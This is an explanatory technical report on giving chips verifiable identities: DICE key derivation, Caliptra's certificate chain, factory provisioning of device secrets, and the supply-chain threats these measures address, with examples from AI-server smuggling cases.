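# Giving Every Chip a Verifiable Identity: DICE, Factory Key Provisioning and Certificate Authorities

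## What a chip identity is and who takes part in issuing one

A chip identity is a secret cryptographic key that only one chip holds, together with a signed document in which the chip's maker vouches for that key. It lets someone identify the chip without seeing or touching it. Network administrators use these identities to admit the right equipment, and buyers can use them to check that a part came from the company named on it.

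Without a verifiable chip identity, a remote party has little evidence of which chip it is communicating with. A sender can give a certain chip's serial number as its own, but in many devices that number is only a value in flash memory, according to the *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), a guide from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware-security standards. A user or an intruder can change the number, and anyone who has read it can program it into another device.

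Numbers on labels are even weaker evidence of identity, because labels can be moved or replaced. In March 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three people over the diversion of AI servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that one of the accused and a broker prepared for a government inspection by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto dummy servers, when the real machines had already gone to China. In a second case, described in the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on graphics processors with those of a fake company. A non-working replica can carry a convincing sticker, but it cannot, on its own, answer a question whose answer depends on a key inside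 the real chip.

### Keys, certificates and attestation

The key is one half of a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. The private key stays inside the chip, and the public key can go to anyone. The chip uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly produce one with the public key alone. To identify a chip, the remote party generates a large random number, sends it to the chip, and checks the signature that comes back. The number has to be new each time, or an eavesdropper could replay an old answer.

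A correct signature does not show whose key made it, so a verifier also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a named device. The organization or system that signs certificates is a certificate authority (CA). A CA's private key is worth far more to a thief than any single chip's, so a careful CA keeps it in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that signs with the key but never releases it.

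The CA that certifies chips usually has a certificate from another CA, and so on up to a root whose public key the party checking the chip already trusts. That party verifies each signature in this certificate chain. The device-identity standard 802.1AR (IEEE, 2018) doesn't specify how long the chain should be and points out that no global root exists. A party that buys from five vendors therefore needs at least five root keys, and has to get each one by a route it trusts.

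To obtain a certificate, the chip, or factory equipment acting for it, sends the CA a certificate signing request (CSR) that contains the public key and a proposed name. The sender signs the request with the matching private key, which shows that it has the key but not that the key is inside a chip.

The chip also needs somewhere to keep a secret when the power is off. Designers commonly use fuses, one-time programmable memory in which a blown bit stays blown. Richardson (2025) notes in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* that on some devices, blowing a fuse takes a voltage that is not normally present, so software cannot alter the contents. An attacker with a high-voltage probe might be able to alter them, but if the fuses hold a key that the device needs at start-up, the device would probably no longer boot.

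A remote party uses a chip's identity to establish which chip is at the other end. To learn what that chip is running, it relies on attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity, code and configuration. As the device starts, each stage of its software measures the next one before launching it by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code does. A verifier later compares these measurements with reference values for the software that should be there. Attestation depends on a reliable identity because, as the Trusted Computing Group observes, the proof would be of little value if a compromised device could present the name and evidence of a clean one.

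In both cases, a correct signature shows that the chip's key took part in the exchange, but not that the chip is in the machine under inspection. A dummy server could pass the inspector's question over a network to the real chip somewhere else and pass the answer back. IEEE forbids conforming devices to offer remote access to their signing operation, and limits use of that operation to components that will not act as a proxy for another device. These rules help against outsiders, but they do much less against an owner who wants to relay the answer, because the owner chooses what software the machine runs.

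### The maker's identity and the owner's identity

IEEE 802.1AR distinguishes two kinds of device identity. The supplier installs one of them, the initial device identifier (IDevID), before the device reaches the customer. The Trusted Computing Group likens it to a cryptographic version of the serial-number plate. The manufacturer signs the certificate, which usually gives the model name, serial number and public key. The IDevID should stay the same for the life of the device, so its validity period is very long.

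The local device identifier, or LDevID, belongs to the owner, who typically creates it when the device first joins the owner's network. It identifies the device within the owner's naming scheme, much as an asset tag does, and can record what the device may do on that network. It can use the IDevID's key pair or a new one. Because an IDevID makes a device easy to recognize wherever it goes, an owner who cares about privacy can disable it and use only the LDevID.

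One of IEEE's examples of how IDevIDs and LDevIDs work together is relevant to smuggling. The supplier tells the customer's network administrator which devices it has shipped to that customer. When a device presents a valid IDevID, the administrator checks its serial number against that information before issuing an LDevID. This assures the customer that nobody diverted the device on the way, but it does not stop a customer who is party to the diversion.

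The standard dates from 2009, and the 2018 edition is still in force. IEEE's *P802.1AR-2018-Rev* (2025) is a maintenance revision whose first draft is dated October 2025.

### Who handles a chip, and what each could steal or forge

The **vendor** designs and sells the chip, and normally runs or hires the CA that certifies it. Whoever controls that CA's signing key can certify a key that belongs to no chip, or attach a real chip's name to a second key, and someone checking the certificate would see nothing wrong. A vendor that also keeps a list of its chips' secrets can impersonate every one of them, and so can anyone who breaks into the list. *RIoT*, a Microsoft paper (England, Marochko and colleagues, 2016), calls such a database a single point of attack and advises vendors to keep no record of the secrets. Vendors also hold other dangerous keys, such as those that authorize firmware updates.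 If one of these leaks, or the vendor loses it, Richardson warns that the vendor may have to recall every device.

The **foundry** makes the silicon from the vendor's design files, so it can read anything that all the chips have in common, including a shared key built into the logic. A dishonest foundry could make more chips than the vendor ordered, or alter the circuit so that it leaks secrets. The extra chips would be physically indistinguishable from the rest, so they could be identified only by their lack of a valid certificate.

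At the **test house**, automatic test equipment powers up each chip, checks it and programs its fuses. If the chip's secret comes from outside, it passes through this equipment. IEEE identifies this transfer as a risk because the chip has no earlier secret to protect it, so someone who gets between the generator and the chip can copy the secret. Generating the secret inside the chip prevents that theft, but the test house could still make a key pair on a laptop and send the CA a well-formed request for it. Unless the CA has other evidence that the key came from a chip, it would certify a chip that does not exist.

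The **board maker** solders the chip into a card or server and tests the assembly. Boards may be sent to another site, even another country, before that test. Richardson says workers commonly load a temporary factory image to set up the device's protected storage, then erase the image. If the secrets are installed only at this stage, the board maker has all the test house's opportunities for abuse. Otherwise, its main opportunity is to substitute a different genuine chip, a salvaged chip, or altered firmware in the flash memory next to the chip.

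The **operator** owns the chip and runs it in a data center, often for years, so it has more time alone with the chip than any other party. It could open the package, probe the circuit to extract the key, and use that key to make another machine impersonate the chip. It can also issue false LDevIDs from its own CA, but only people who trust that CA would accept them.

The **verifier** is whoever checks an attestation and its certificate chain. It usually needs only public keys and reference measurements, which a thief could not use to impersonate a chip. Some small devices instead use symmetric cryptography, which takes less circuitry but requires both ends to share one secret. The verifier then needs access to the device's secret and could use it to forge the device's answers. A verifier can also misreport what it found, and no key in the chip can prevent that.

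A certificate alone does not show which of these weaknesses the vendor has fixed. IEEE tries to make up for this by requiring suppliers who claim conformance to disclose how they generate and install IDevID secrets, and what they plan to do if those secrets or the CA's signing credentials are stolen.

### Where DICE came from, and how it differs from a TPM

The established way to give a computer a protected key is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor, commonly a separate chip, that stores keys, signs with them and records measurements. England and colleagues found it impractical for tiny internet-connected devices, where it would add too much to cost and power use, and for protecting the TPM itself. The TPM's software is complex and needs updates in the field, and if an attacker compromises it, there is unlikely to be a second TPM to help restore trust in the first.

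Their design gives each chip one secret, which only the first start-up code can read before hardware hides it until the next restart. That code passes on a key that depends on both the secret and the next program to run. The best-protected keys exist only briefly during start-up, whereas a conventional security processor keeps its keys available all the time behind a barrier. The design needs so little hardware that England and colleagues put the materials cost at close to zero.

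The hardware part of this scheme is now called the Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE. In August 2017 Mattoon (2017), who co-wrote the RIoT paper, presented it at a flash-memory conference as the continuing work of a Trusted Computing Group workgroup. A draft was out for public review, and chip makers had made their first announcements. The Trusted Computing Group dates its first published hardware requirements to 22 March 2018. The current version is its *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), revised in August 2024. Its stated audience is designers of programmable components who have no access to a TPM. Among other changes, the revision renamed the code that runs straight after DICE from "first mutable code" to "first measured code", because DICE always measures this code but in some chips nobody can change it.

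DICE needs less added hardware than a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group expects DICE to take a 256-bit register and a latch inside a chip the designer is already making. It expects a TPM to take a separate package, about five millimeters square, that draws less than a tenth of a watt. Several processor vendors now build the TPM's functions into their own chips, which reduces the difference.

Basic DICE provides less protection than a TPM. A TPM has protected storage and a random-number generator, and its hardware keeps private keys hidden even from the device it serves. Basic DICE protects only its one secret in hardware and relies on each layer of software to erase or guard its own keys. DICE is less exposed to some physical attacks because it sits inside the chip and has no pins to probe, whereas a thief can probe the wires leading to a separate TPM, or unsolder it and fit another, which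 changes the device's identity. However, TPMs that pass the Trusted Computing Group's security evaluation must resist tampering, while a DICE chip's resistance depends on how its vendor designed it. Large machines may well have both, with a TPM for the operating system's secrets and DICE in the disk and network controllers.

TPM and DICE identities also differ in how long they last. A TPM can store an identity key for years, even if the software around it changes. DICE keys depend by default on the code as well as the chip, so a change to the first measured code gives the device a new identity. This is a problem for an IDevID, which should last for the device's lifetime. England and colleagues proposed keeping the first layer very simple and never changing it, so that the identity derived there stays the same when everything above it is updated. The Trusted Computing Group lets the manufacturer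 either put the first measured code in read-only memory or allow the identity to change and deal with the consequences. Some engineers see the instability as an advantage because it forces a new identity key whenever the trusted software changes.

### The order of the work

A TPM can generate its own keys, but DICE needs someone to provision a secret first. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that none of its specifications cover that step, so the vendor has to work it out, and the decisions depend on one another. The vendor first decides how the chip derives its keys from the secret, because that determines which keys need certificates. It then decides where the secret comes from, and after that plans the work on the test line. There, either the vendor writes the secret into fuses or the chip produces it internally, and the vendor certifies the resulting public key. The CA and its HSMs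 have to be ready by the time chips reach the test line. The public documents for Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design for data-center chips, show such choices in a real design.

After delivery, operators enroll the chips in their own certificate systems. Over the following years, operators and the vendor must replace keys and algorithms while the chips stay in service, and find and revoke stolen or copied identities. AI chips number in the millions, and the people who want to check their identities may include outsiders who neither made nor own the chips.

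## Deriving a chip's keys layer by layer from one secret

A DICE chip keeps one permanent secret, the unique device secret (UDS), and derives its identity keys from it every time it starts. In the basic scheme, each derivation also uses a measurement of the software about to run. If that software hasn't changed, the chip derives the same keys again, so it doesn't need to store any private keys while the power is off.

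### One boot, from reset to handover

In the sequence set out by the Trusted Computing Group, a reset starts the DICE, which at that moment is the only part of the chip able to read the UDS. The DICE hashes the first measured code (FMC) and may add measurements of hardware state or settings that could influence how that code runs. It then puts the measurement and the UDS through a one-way function, which nobody can feasibly reverse, to produce the compound device identifier (CDI). Despite its name, the CDI is a secret. Next, the DICE blocks access to the UDS until the next reset and erases any traces of it from memory. Finally, it passes the CDI to the FMC and starts that code at a fixed address.

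The UDS must be inaccessible before the FMC starts. Otherwise, malicious code in the FMC's place could read the UDS, look up the hash of the genuine code, and compute the CDI that the genuine code would have received. Designers can prevent this with memory that allows only one read per boot, a circuit that checks whether the processor is executing DICE instructions, or a separate secure coprocessor that runs the DICE.

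The Trusted Computing Group gives two formulas for the CDI:

`CDI = H(UDS || H(FMC))`

`CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))`

H is a hash function, and the two bars mean the DICE joins the values end to end. HMAC is a standard way to hash a message with a secret key. Here the UDS is the key and the measurement is the message.

HMAC protects the UDS better than a plain hash does. Someone who steals a CDI can often find out the measurement too, because many people may have copies of the firmware, so the UDS is the only unknown left. Against that attacker, HMAC offers as many bits of security as the hash has output bits, while a plain hash offers about half as many. With a 256-bit hash, HMAC gives 256 bits of security and the plain hash gives about 128. Searching 2^128 possibilities is still infeasible, but the one-way function must also preserve the full strength of the UDS, and a designer who wanted 256-bit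 strength from a plain hash would need about 512 bits of output. The manufacturer may choose either formula, since no other device has to repeat the calculation.

The UDS values in different chips must be statistically unique and uncorrelated, so that learning one does not help anyone guess another. Only the DICE may read the UDS, and nothing else in the system may use it as an identity value. The UDS must also be long enough for the algorithms the chip will use, because no key can be stronger than the secret it comes from.

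A debug port could be used to get around that last rule, so the chip may open one only at reset, or later if software that runs after the DICE explicitly enables it. While the port is open, any attempt to read the UDS, even by the DICE, must fail or return an unrelated value such as all zeros. A chip that restarts in debug mode therefore derives keys that do not match its real identity.

No part of this sequence measures the DICE. This hardly matters in simple chips, because their DICE must be unchangeable by the end of manufacturing. In more complex chips, the manufacturer may be able to update the DICE through a secure process, and such an update should not change the CDI. A remote party then can't tell from the chip's keys that the DICE has changed, and has to trust the manufacturer's update process.

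### From one layer to the next

The FMC is usually a small program that starts a larger one, and it can treat that program as the DICE treated the FMC. It measures the next layer, combines the measurement with its own CDI, and hands over the result:

`CDI[n+1] = KDF(CDI[n], measurement of layer n+1)`

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way function that makes new keys from an existing secret. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, which fills in many details that the Trusted Computing Group leaves to implementers, requires each layer to destroy or lock its CDI before the next layer starts. It also forbids a layer from offering later layers a service that uses its CDI on their behalf.

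A change to one layer alters the CDI of that layer and every later one, but not the earlier ones. This also limits the damage from a break-in. An attacker who takes over layer 3 can compute the secrets of layers 4 and 5, but not the CDI of layer 2. When the vendor repairs layer 3, layer 2 measures the new code and derives a new CDI, which the attacker cannot calculate from the old one. The Trusted Computing Group suggests such an update to retire a leaked CDI, particularly if the code being updated caused the leak.

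A remote party would have to know a CDI to check it, so each layer derives a key pair from its CDI. In Google's profile, a KDF produces a 32-byte seed from the CDI, and a signature algorithm generates the key pair from that seed. The seed can serve directly as the private key for Ed25519, the profile's default algorithm, but needs further processing for ECDSA, an older alternative. The derivation uses no randomness, so the same CDI always gives the same key pair.

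That can conflict with FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, which requires keys to come from an approved random bit generator. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft released for public review in July, describes a workaround for chips that cannot restart the generator from the same seed at every boot. The chip generates the key pair once and stores it encrypted under a key that depends on the CDI. If the firmware changes, the chip derives a different encryption key and can no longer decrypt the old key pair.

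The verifier also needs a certificate for each public key. A vendor can certify a chip's first key in the factory, but it can't certify keys for firmware that hasn't been written yet, so the chip certifies those itself. Before handing over control, each layer signs a certificate containing the next layer's public key and measurement, then deletes its own private key. A layer that does this is an embedded certificate authority. The verifier follows the signatures from the vendor's root to the chip's first key, and from there through the layers to the key that signed the attestation.

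The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026), another July review draft, requires an embedded CA's own certificate to permit it to sign certificates but not revocation lists, so another party has to revoke any certificate the CA issues.

Each of these certificates is only as reliable as the layer that signed it. If layer 2 is malicious, it can put a false measurement of layer 3 into a valid certificate. A verifier must therefore start with the earliest layer and accept each layer's measurement before relying on what that layer signed.

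### Separate secrets for attestation and for stored data

Devices also need keys for sealing, which means encrypting data so that only the same device in the same state can decrypt it. A CDI that changes with every firmware update is a poor source for such a key, because the first security patch would lock the owner out of the disk. Google therefore has two CDIs, an attestation CDI in every implementation and an optional sealing CDI. Apart from a length and a text label in each, the formulas are:

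`CDI_Attest[n+1] = KDF(CDI_Attest[n], H(code + config + authority + mode + hidden))`

`CDI_Seal[n+1] = KDF(CDI_Seal[n], H(authority + mode + hidden))`

"Code" is the hash of the next program, and "config" describes its security settings. "Authority" represents the public key or keys whose signatures the device accepts on its software. "Mode" is one byte that indicates whether the device is unconfigured, operating normally, being debugged or in recovery. "Hidden" is an optional value that appears in no certificate, such as a secret that changes when the device gets a new owner.

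The sealing formula leaves out the code and the configuration, so an update signed under the same authority can still open the data, though a device in debug mode cannot. An old release with a known flaw also gets the same sealing CDI if that authority signed it. If the device doesn't check signatures, any program gets it, which is why Google says sealing works well only with some kind of verified boot. Google also describes an additional hardware function that shuts out old releases by giving each release the keys for its own and earlier versions, but not for later ones.

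### Caliptra's chain of keys

Caliptra applies this scheme inside processors, accelerators and other data-center chips. It occupies about a quarter of a square millimeter, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-source hardware group that hosts the project. It starts up and generates its certificate chain in less than 200 milliseconds.

Its first program is in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. At a cold reset, a full restart of the chip, hardware decrypts the UDS from the fuses into a key vault. The ROM can tell the cryptographic hardware which slot of the vault to use, but the secrets are not visible to it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for the ROM, gives these derivations:

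`IDevID CDI = KDF(UDS, "idevid_cdi")`

`LDevID CDI = HMAC(HMAC(IDevID CDI, "ldevid_cdi"), field entropy)`

`AliasFMC CDI = KDF(LDevID CDI, "alias_fmc_cdi", PCR0)`

The quoted words are fixed labels that keep keys for different purposes distinct. The ROM derives two key pairs from each CDI, one for ECDSA and one for ML-DSA-87, a newer signature algorithm designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

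The ROM first derives the CDI for the initial device identity (IDevID) and immediately clears the UDS from the vault. It then derives the local identity (LDevID), which also depends on field entropy, random bits that an owner can burn into the chip after delivery. The ROM signs the LDevID certificates with the IDevID private keys, then clears those keys before it loads any firmware.

AliasFMC is the first key that depends on firmware. FMC stands for "first mutable code", an old Trusted Computing Group term that CHIPS Alliance still uses for the first part of Caliptra's updatable firmware, which runs after the ROM. The ROM records the FMC's hash in PCR0, a register where the chip accumulates measurements by hashing each new value together with the existing contents. The ROM also adds to PCR0 the chip's lifecycle and debug state, the firmware's security version number, and the public keys with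 which the vendor and the owner sign firmware.

The first mutable code then mixes its CDI with the measurement of the main firmware, called the runtime, to make the AliasRT key. This code signs the AliasRT certificate but does not pass its own CDI or key to the runtime. The runtime provides the last layer, the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), a service that derives keys and signs with them for the rest of the chip. The chip's other components store their own measurements in Caliptra as they start.

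IDevID stays the same through every firmware update because none of its inputs comes from firmware. Only the ROM uses its private key, and the ROM never changes during the chip's life. In the Trusted Computing Group's current terms, the ROM is Caliptra's first measured code because it is the first program to work with a CDI. CHIPS Alliance does not describe it that way, and the match is inexact because the ROM also performs some of the DICE's functions and its CDI is derived from a fixed label instead of a hash of the ROM. Omitting the hash does not make the key less stable, since the hash would never change on a given chip. Google's profile gets the same stability by deriving the chip's first signing key directly from the UDS.

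### Which events change which keys

A new input changes the key of its own layer and all the keys after it. For Caliptra, the derivations that CHIPS Alliance publishes lead to these results:

| Event | IDevID | LDevID | AliasFMC | AliasRT and DPE keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update to the first mutable code | Same | Same | New | New |
| Update to the runtime only | Same | Same | Same, unless the security version number changes | New |
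| Debug unlock | Real key unavailable | Real key unavailable | Different | Different |
| New owner key for signing firmware | Same | Same | New | New |
| New field entropy | Same | New | New | New |

The ROM derives keys only at a cold reset, so a change that affects LDevID or AliasFMC takes effect at the next one. A runtime update can take effect without a cold reset, but it cannot change the owner key, because the ROM checks that the key is the same as at the last cold reset.

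Caliptra normally clears its secrets or replaces them with debug values before it opens the debug port, so an engineer with a probe attached can't use the production identity. The fuses still hold the same UDS, so the chip can derive its real keys again, but only after someone locks the port and restarts the chip.

Raising the minimum security version recorded in the fuses, a routine precaution against old firmware, also produces a new AliasFMC key. This happens even if the firmware stays the same, because PCR0 includes that minimum version. A verifier that kept a list of known AliasFMC public keys would then reject the chip. It is safer to follow the certificate chain from IDevID or LDevID and judge the measurements in it.

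Caliptra needs more stable secrets for some purposes, and the ROM provides them with what CHIPS Alliance calls a key ladder. The ladder starts from the LDevID CDI and has one key for each security version number. A one-way function turns the key for version 8 into the key for version 7, and so on. Firmware at version 7 can therefore get the keys for versions 7 and below, but not the key for version 8. This has the same effect as the version-limited sealing keys in Google's profile.

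### What the certificates contain

The two July 2026 drafts, version 1.2 of the certificate profiles and version 1.3 of the attestation architecture, describe the contents of DICE certificates in detail. Both are open for comment and may change, and the Trusted Computing Group advises readers not to design products from them.

The certificate profiles include key-purpose identifiers, which are standard codes that describe what a key is for. One code marks initial identity keys and another marks local identity keys, with similar pairs for keys that sign attestations and keys that sign reference measurements. A separate code marks an embedded CA. A verifier can use these codes to reject a valid key used for the wrong purpose. The field lists that CHIPS Alliance publishes for Caliptra's IDevID, LDevID and alias certificates include none of these codes.

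Caliptra also uses the name LDevID more loosely than the draft profile, which requires an LDevID certificate to chain to the owner's CA. Caliptra's ROM signs the LDevID certificate with IDevID, which normally chains to the vendor. Caliptra can still meet the draft's requirement if the owner's CA certifies the IDevID public key, as CHIPS Alliance allows, or certifies the LDevID key directly.

The measurements are in an extension called TcbInfo. TCB stands for trusted computing base, the components a device's security depends on. TcbInfo can include a component's vendor, model, version, security version number and layer, along with hashes of its firmware or settings. Anything that affects the CDI must appear in the evidence, except values that physically cannot be changed on the device. Without this rule, two chips could have different keys for reasons a verifier could not see.

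TcbInfo also has flags for conditions such as debug access, recovery mode, and software that the device does not measure again once it is in memory. An optional mask shows which flags are meaningful. If the mask includes the debug flag and that flag is off, the signer asserts that debugging is disabled. If the mask omits the debug flag, a verifier must ignore that flag. Caliptra's AliasFMC certificate contains the debug flag, hashes of the security settings and of the first mutable code, and two security version numbers, one from the firmware and one from the fuses. The AliasRT certificate adds the runtime's hash.

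The certificates identify the chip by a universal entity identifier (UEID). Caliptra's ROM reads it from the fuses, where the vendor has stored a 128-bit serial number and a code for the type of identifier. The attestation draft calls for UEID content that contributes to the CDI, but Caliptra's published derivations do not use the UEID. The link between the UEID and the key therefore depends on the vendor's signature on the IDevID certificate, which contains both.

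The IDevID and LDevID certificates have the expiry date 99991231235959Z, the last second of the year 9999, which by convention means that a certificate has no defined expiry date. They use it because a chip may have no trustworthy clock when it creates a certificate, and because IDevID has to last as long as the hardware. The drawback is that a stolen key never expires on its own. The alias certificates instead take their start and end dates from the signed firmware package, so the vendor or the owner can give them a shorter life.

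### What a boot measurement misses

A measurement at start-up describes software before it runs, but an attacker may compromise it afterwards. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber, 2022) demonstrated this problem on a small Bluetooth microcontroller. TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use", the gap between checking something and relying on it.

They put a memory bug into the device's firmware and exploited it over the network while the device was running. Their malware copied the valid attestation key and its certificate, then altered the firmware. At the next boot, DICE derived a different key because the firmware had changed, as intended. The malware then replaced the new key with the saved one, and the device continued to pass attestation. A real attacker would need an exploitable bug and a copy of the firmware, but could develop the attack on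 one purchased device and use it against every other device with the same software.

Hristozov and colleagues compare five countermeasures and consider two the best fit for most uses. One is to add a fresh input to the key derivation at every boot, such as a counter or a random number from the verifier, so that a key saved from an earlier boot is useless. The other is to have the top software layer attest before it does anything else, then delete the key before the device accepts any network traffic. Both require permanent storage for a counter or random number and a restart for every new attestation. A firmware update also produces a new key, but if the update does not fix the bug, the attacker can break in again and steal the new key.

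The microcontroller in this experiment stored its attestation key in ordinary memory. Caliptra keeps its private keys in the key vault, which should make them much harder to copy. But even without copying a key, malicious runtime firmware could falsify the measurements that other components had stored in Caliptra's working memory, as CHIPS Alliance acknowledges.

Live updates make this more serious, because a bad version can be installed and replaced without a restart. Suppose a chip starts with version A, moves to a flawed version B, and then to a good version C. A check of the version at boot and the version running now would find A and C, and miss B. Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative register, PCR3. The first mutable code adds a measurement to it every time it launches a runtime, and version B can't remove its own measurement.

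To check that a chip has not run version B since its last cold boot, a verifier sends a new random number and gets back a signature from a DPE key, the certificate chain, and a log of launches. The verifier decides whether to trust the chip's identity, then checks the first mutable code and the current runtime against known good values. If these checks pass, it can trust the PCR3 value in the DPE certificate. It then recomputes that value from the log. A match proves that the log is complete, so the verifier can search it for version B.

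DPE keys depend on the sequence of updates, so a chip that went from A to B to C has different keys from one that started with C. Data sealed to one of the updated chip's keys would become unreadable at the next restart, when the chip starts directly with C. To prevent this, the chip can use the DPE before shutting down to predict the public key it will have after the restart, and then reseal the data to that key.

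PCR3 records which runtime versions Caliptra launched, but not what happened while they ran. If an intruder exploits an unknown bug in version C while it is running, the log still shows an approved version that started normally.

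## Choosing how each chip gets its secret

Before production starts, the vendor has to decide where each chip's UDS will come from and who will handle it on the way.

Richardson sorts identity keys by their origin. A device-generated key comes from the device's random number generator. An infrastructure-generated key comes from a factory system such as an HSM, and the tester writes it into the device. A co-generated key comes from a seed that the chip supplier puts in the chip and shares with the device maker, so the chip and the device maker can both compute the same key. Richardson nicknames the three methods avocado, broccoli and carrot, and does not rank them. The current version of this taxonomy is draft 21, dated 24 August 2026, which is under review for publication.

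Another option is a physical unclonable function (PUF), which recovers a secret from tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same design. In December 2025, Richardson mentioned PUFs as a possible basis for the shared seed, but the August version drops that sentence from its discussion of seeds. A PUF that nobody can read from outside the chip is closer to on-chip generation than to a shared seed.

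The same options exist for a UDS:

| Method | Who can know the secret | If the random source is poor | Work on the test line | If the vendor loses its records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip generates it | Only the chip | Secrets may repeat or be guessable | Chip must generate it before the CA can certify its key | Vendor needs the chips to recover their public keys |
| HSM generates it and tester injects it | HSM, tester and anyone who intercepts it | One fault can affect every chip | Vendor can prepare certificates in advance | Vendor can recompute public keys if it kept the secrets |
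| Chip and device maker share a seed | Chip supplier and device maker | The supplier's generator is at fault, not the chip's | Device maker can prepare certificates elsewhere | Either party can recompute public keys if it kept the seeds |
| PUF recovers it | Only the chip | Similar chips may have related secrets | Chip must measure the PUF before the CA can certify its key | Vendor needs the chips to recover their public keys |

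### Generation on the chip

Generating the secret on the chip keeps it away from factory staff and equipment, but the vendor then relies on a random number generator that is hard to check from outside. Richardson cites a case in which a survey of public keys exposed a generator failure and led to a successful attack on the private keys.

The code that runs the generator matters too. Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE provisioning* describes a design in which a chip makes its hardware unique key with its own generator, but the code for this step arrives through a debugger, in a bundle that also contains other keys. Someone who replaced that code could make the chip store a key they already knew. Caliptra reduces this risk by keeping the code in ROM.

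Generating the number takes little time. CHIPS Alliance says seeding Caliptra's generator can take a few milliseconds. The wait for a certificate may be longer, because the CA cannot start until the chip has its key. Richardson reports that production managers worry about the line stopping while it waits for the CA to respond.

Once the chip has a key, it must not generate another. Otherwise, someone with physical access might return it to its unconfigured state and give it a new identity. The vendor's CA would not certify that identity, but a thief who only wanted to take over the device might not need the certificate.

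### Injection from outside

An HSM lets the vendor test a few random number generators instead of one in every chip. Google describes a scheme that takes full advantage of this. The vendor generates a UDS in a controlled environment, computes the matching public key and makes a certificate for that key. The factory later writes the UDS into a chip, destroys the source copy and stores the certificate on the device. The factory needs no CA on site, and a broken network connection does not stop production.

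But the secret exists outside the chip, perhaps for weeks, and someone could copy it. The factory can shorten the exposure by generating each secret just before installing it and never storing it. Richardson points out that the line then has to wait for each chip's certificate again, which removes much of the benefit.

A new chip usually has no key to decrypt an incoming secret, so Richardson considers a direct, private wired connection acceptable in some cases. Some devices have built-in support for a safer transfer. Microchip's *Manufacturing Flows* describes a process that protects the first injection with two HSMs and an authorization protocol that the device supports.

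### A shared seed, or a contribution from each side

In Richardson's co-generated method, the chip supplier puts a different random seed, typically of at least 256 bits, into each chip and sends a copy to the device maker, often by courier in batches. The device generates a key pair from the seed when it first starts. The device maker runs the same calculation on a separate system, certifies the public key, and destroys its copies of the private key and the seed.

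The device maker can do this work in another country, before or after its factory assembles the device, so the factory never handles a secret. The device also needs no random number generator for the purpose. Richardson identifies the delivery of the seeds as the least secure step. The chips may also cost more because their supplier has to run a more secure factory and keep a separate inventory for each customer.

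Google has a different scheme in which the chip and the factory each contribute at least 256 bits of randomness:

`UDS = KDF(internal entropy, external entropy)`

The internal part comes from the chip's random number generator or a PUF. The factory injects the external part once and keeps no copy. The chip combines the two at every boot to produce the UDS. An attacker would need both parts, so copying the external part at the factory would not be enough, and neither would predicting the output of a faulty generator. This protects the UDS better than a shared seed, which gives each side the whole secret. However, the factory has to read a public key from every chip before the CA can certify it.

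### Physical unclonable functions

A PUF circuit compares components designed to be identical, such as pairs of transistors, and turns their random differences into bits. Some of these differences are so small that heat or age can reverse them. Many designs therefore store correction data that lets the chip recover the same secret each time. This data should not reveal the secret to anyone who reads it.

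In Design & Reuse's *From Specification to Silicon* (2026), eMemory, which sells PUF circuits, proposes using its PUF directly as Caliptra's UDS. The chip vendor would then not have to inject a secret or pay for the HSMs that injection requires. It would still need a CA with its own HSM, because the PUF gives the chip a secret but no evidence of who made the chip.

eMemory's main security argument concerns ordinary fuses. After an attacker strips away a chip's upper layers, an electron microscope can show which fuses have blown, and so reveal the stored bits. A PUF has no blown fuses to photograph. This is a real advantage against that attack, although the vendor must also show that the PUF's bits are unpredictable and stay the same for the life of the chip. If the layout or the manufacturing process pushes certain bits toward the same value on every chip, the secrets contain less randomness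 than their length suggests. If the bits drift too far for the correction data, the chip loses its identity and nobody can restore it.

### Which records the vendor needs to keep

A chip keeps its identity even if the vendor loses its certificate, because the IDevID key pair stays the same and Caliptra's firmware can output the public key. CHIPS Alliance recommends storing the CA's signature in fuses and a certificate template in the firmware image. Software on the chip can then recreate the exact certificate the CA issued by filling in the public key and other details and attaching the signature.

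Signatures made with the newer algorithm, ML-DSA-87, are harder to store in fuses. Each takes 4,627 bytes, or about 37,000 fuse bits, compared with 96 bytes for an ECDSA signature. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* allows the vendor to keep the signatures in other permanent storage on the chip or in an accessible service.

If the signature is gone as well, the CA has to sign again and needs some evidence that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. For this, Google's third scheme uses a database that holds only a hash of each chip's public key. An online CA certifies any key whose hash the manufacturer approves. The requester doesn't have to prove they hold the private key, because without it they can't use the certificate to impersonate the chip. The database must be protected from tampering, but stealing it reveals no chip's secret.

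If the manufacturer loses this database too, the only way to rebuild it is to read the public keys from the chips again, and many of those chips may be in customers' machines. A manufacturer that had kept a copy of every UDS could recompute the public keys, but England and colleagues advise against keeping such copies.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which run sensitive code in protected areas of memory, rely on two keys in the processor's fuses, and Intel handles each key differently. Intel says it generates the root provisioning key in its own facility and keeps a copy. It later uses that copy to check that a processor requesting an attestation key is genuine. Intel says it does not keep the root seal key and tries to erase all traces of it from the production line. The keys that encrypt a customer's stored data depend on the seal key, so Intel's database alone is not enough to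 decrypt that data. Customers cannot verify the erasure.

The difference comes from the two keys' purposes. Intel needed a way to recognize its processors, whereas only the processor needs to decrypt its stored data. A DICE vendor can recognize a chip by its public key, so the vendor has less reason to keep a copy of any secret.

### Caliptra's two routes to a seed

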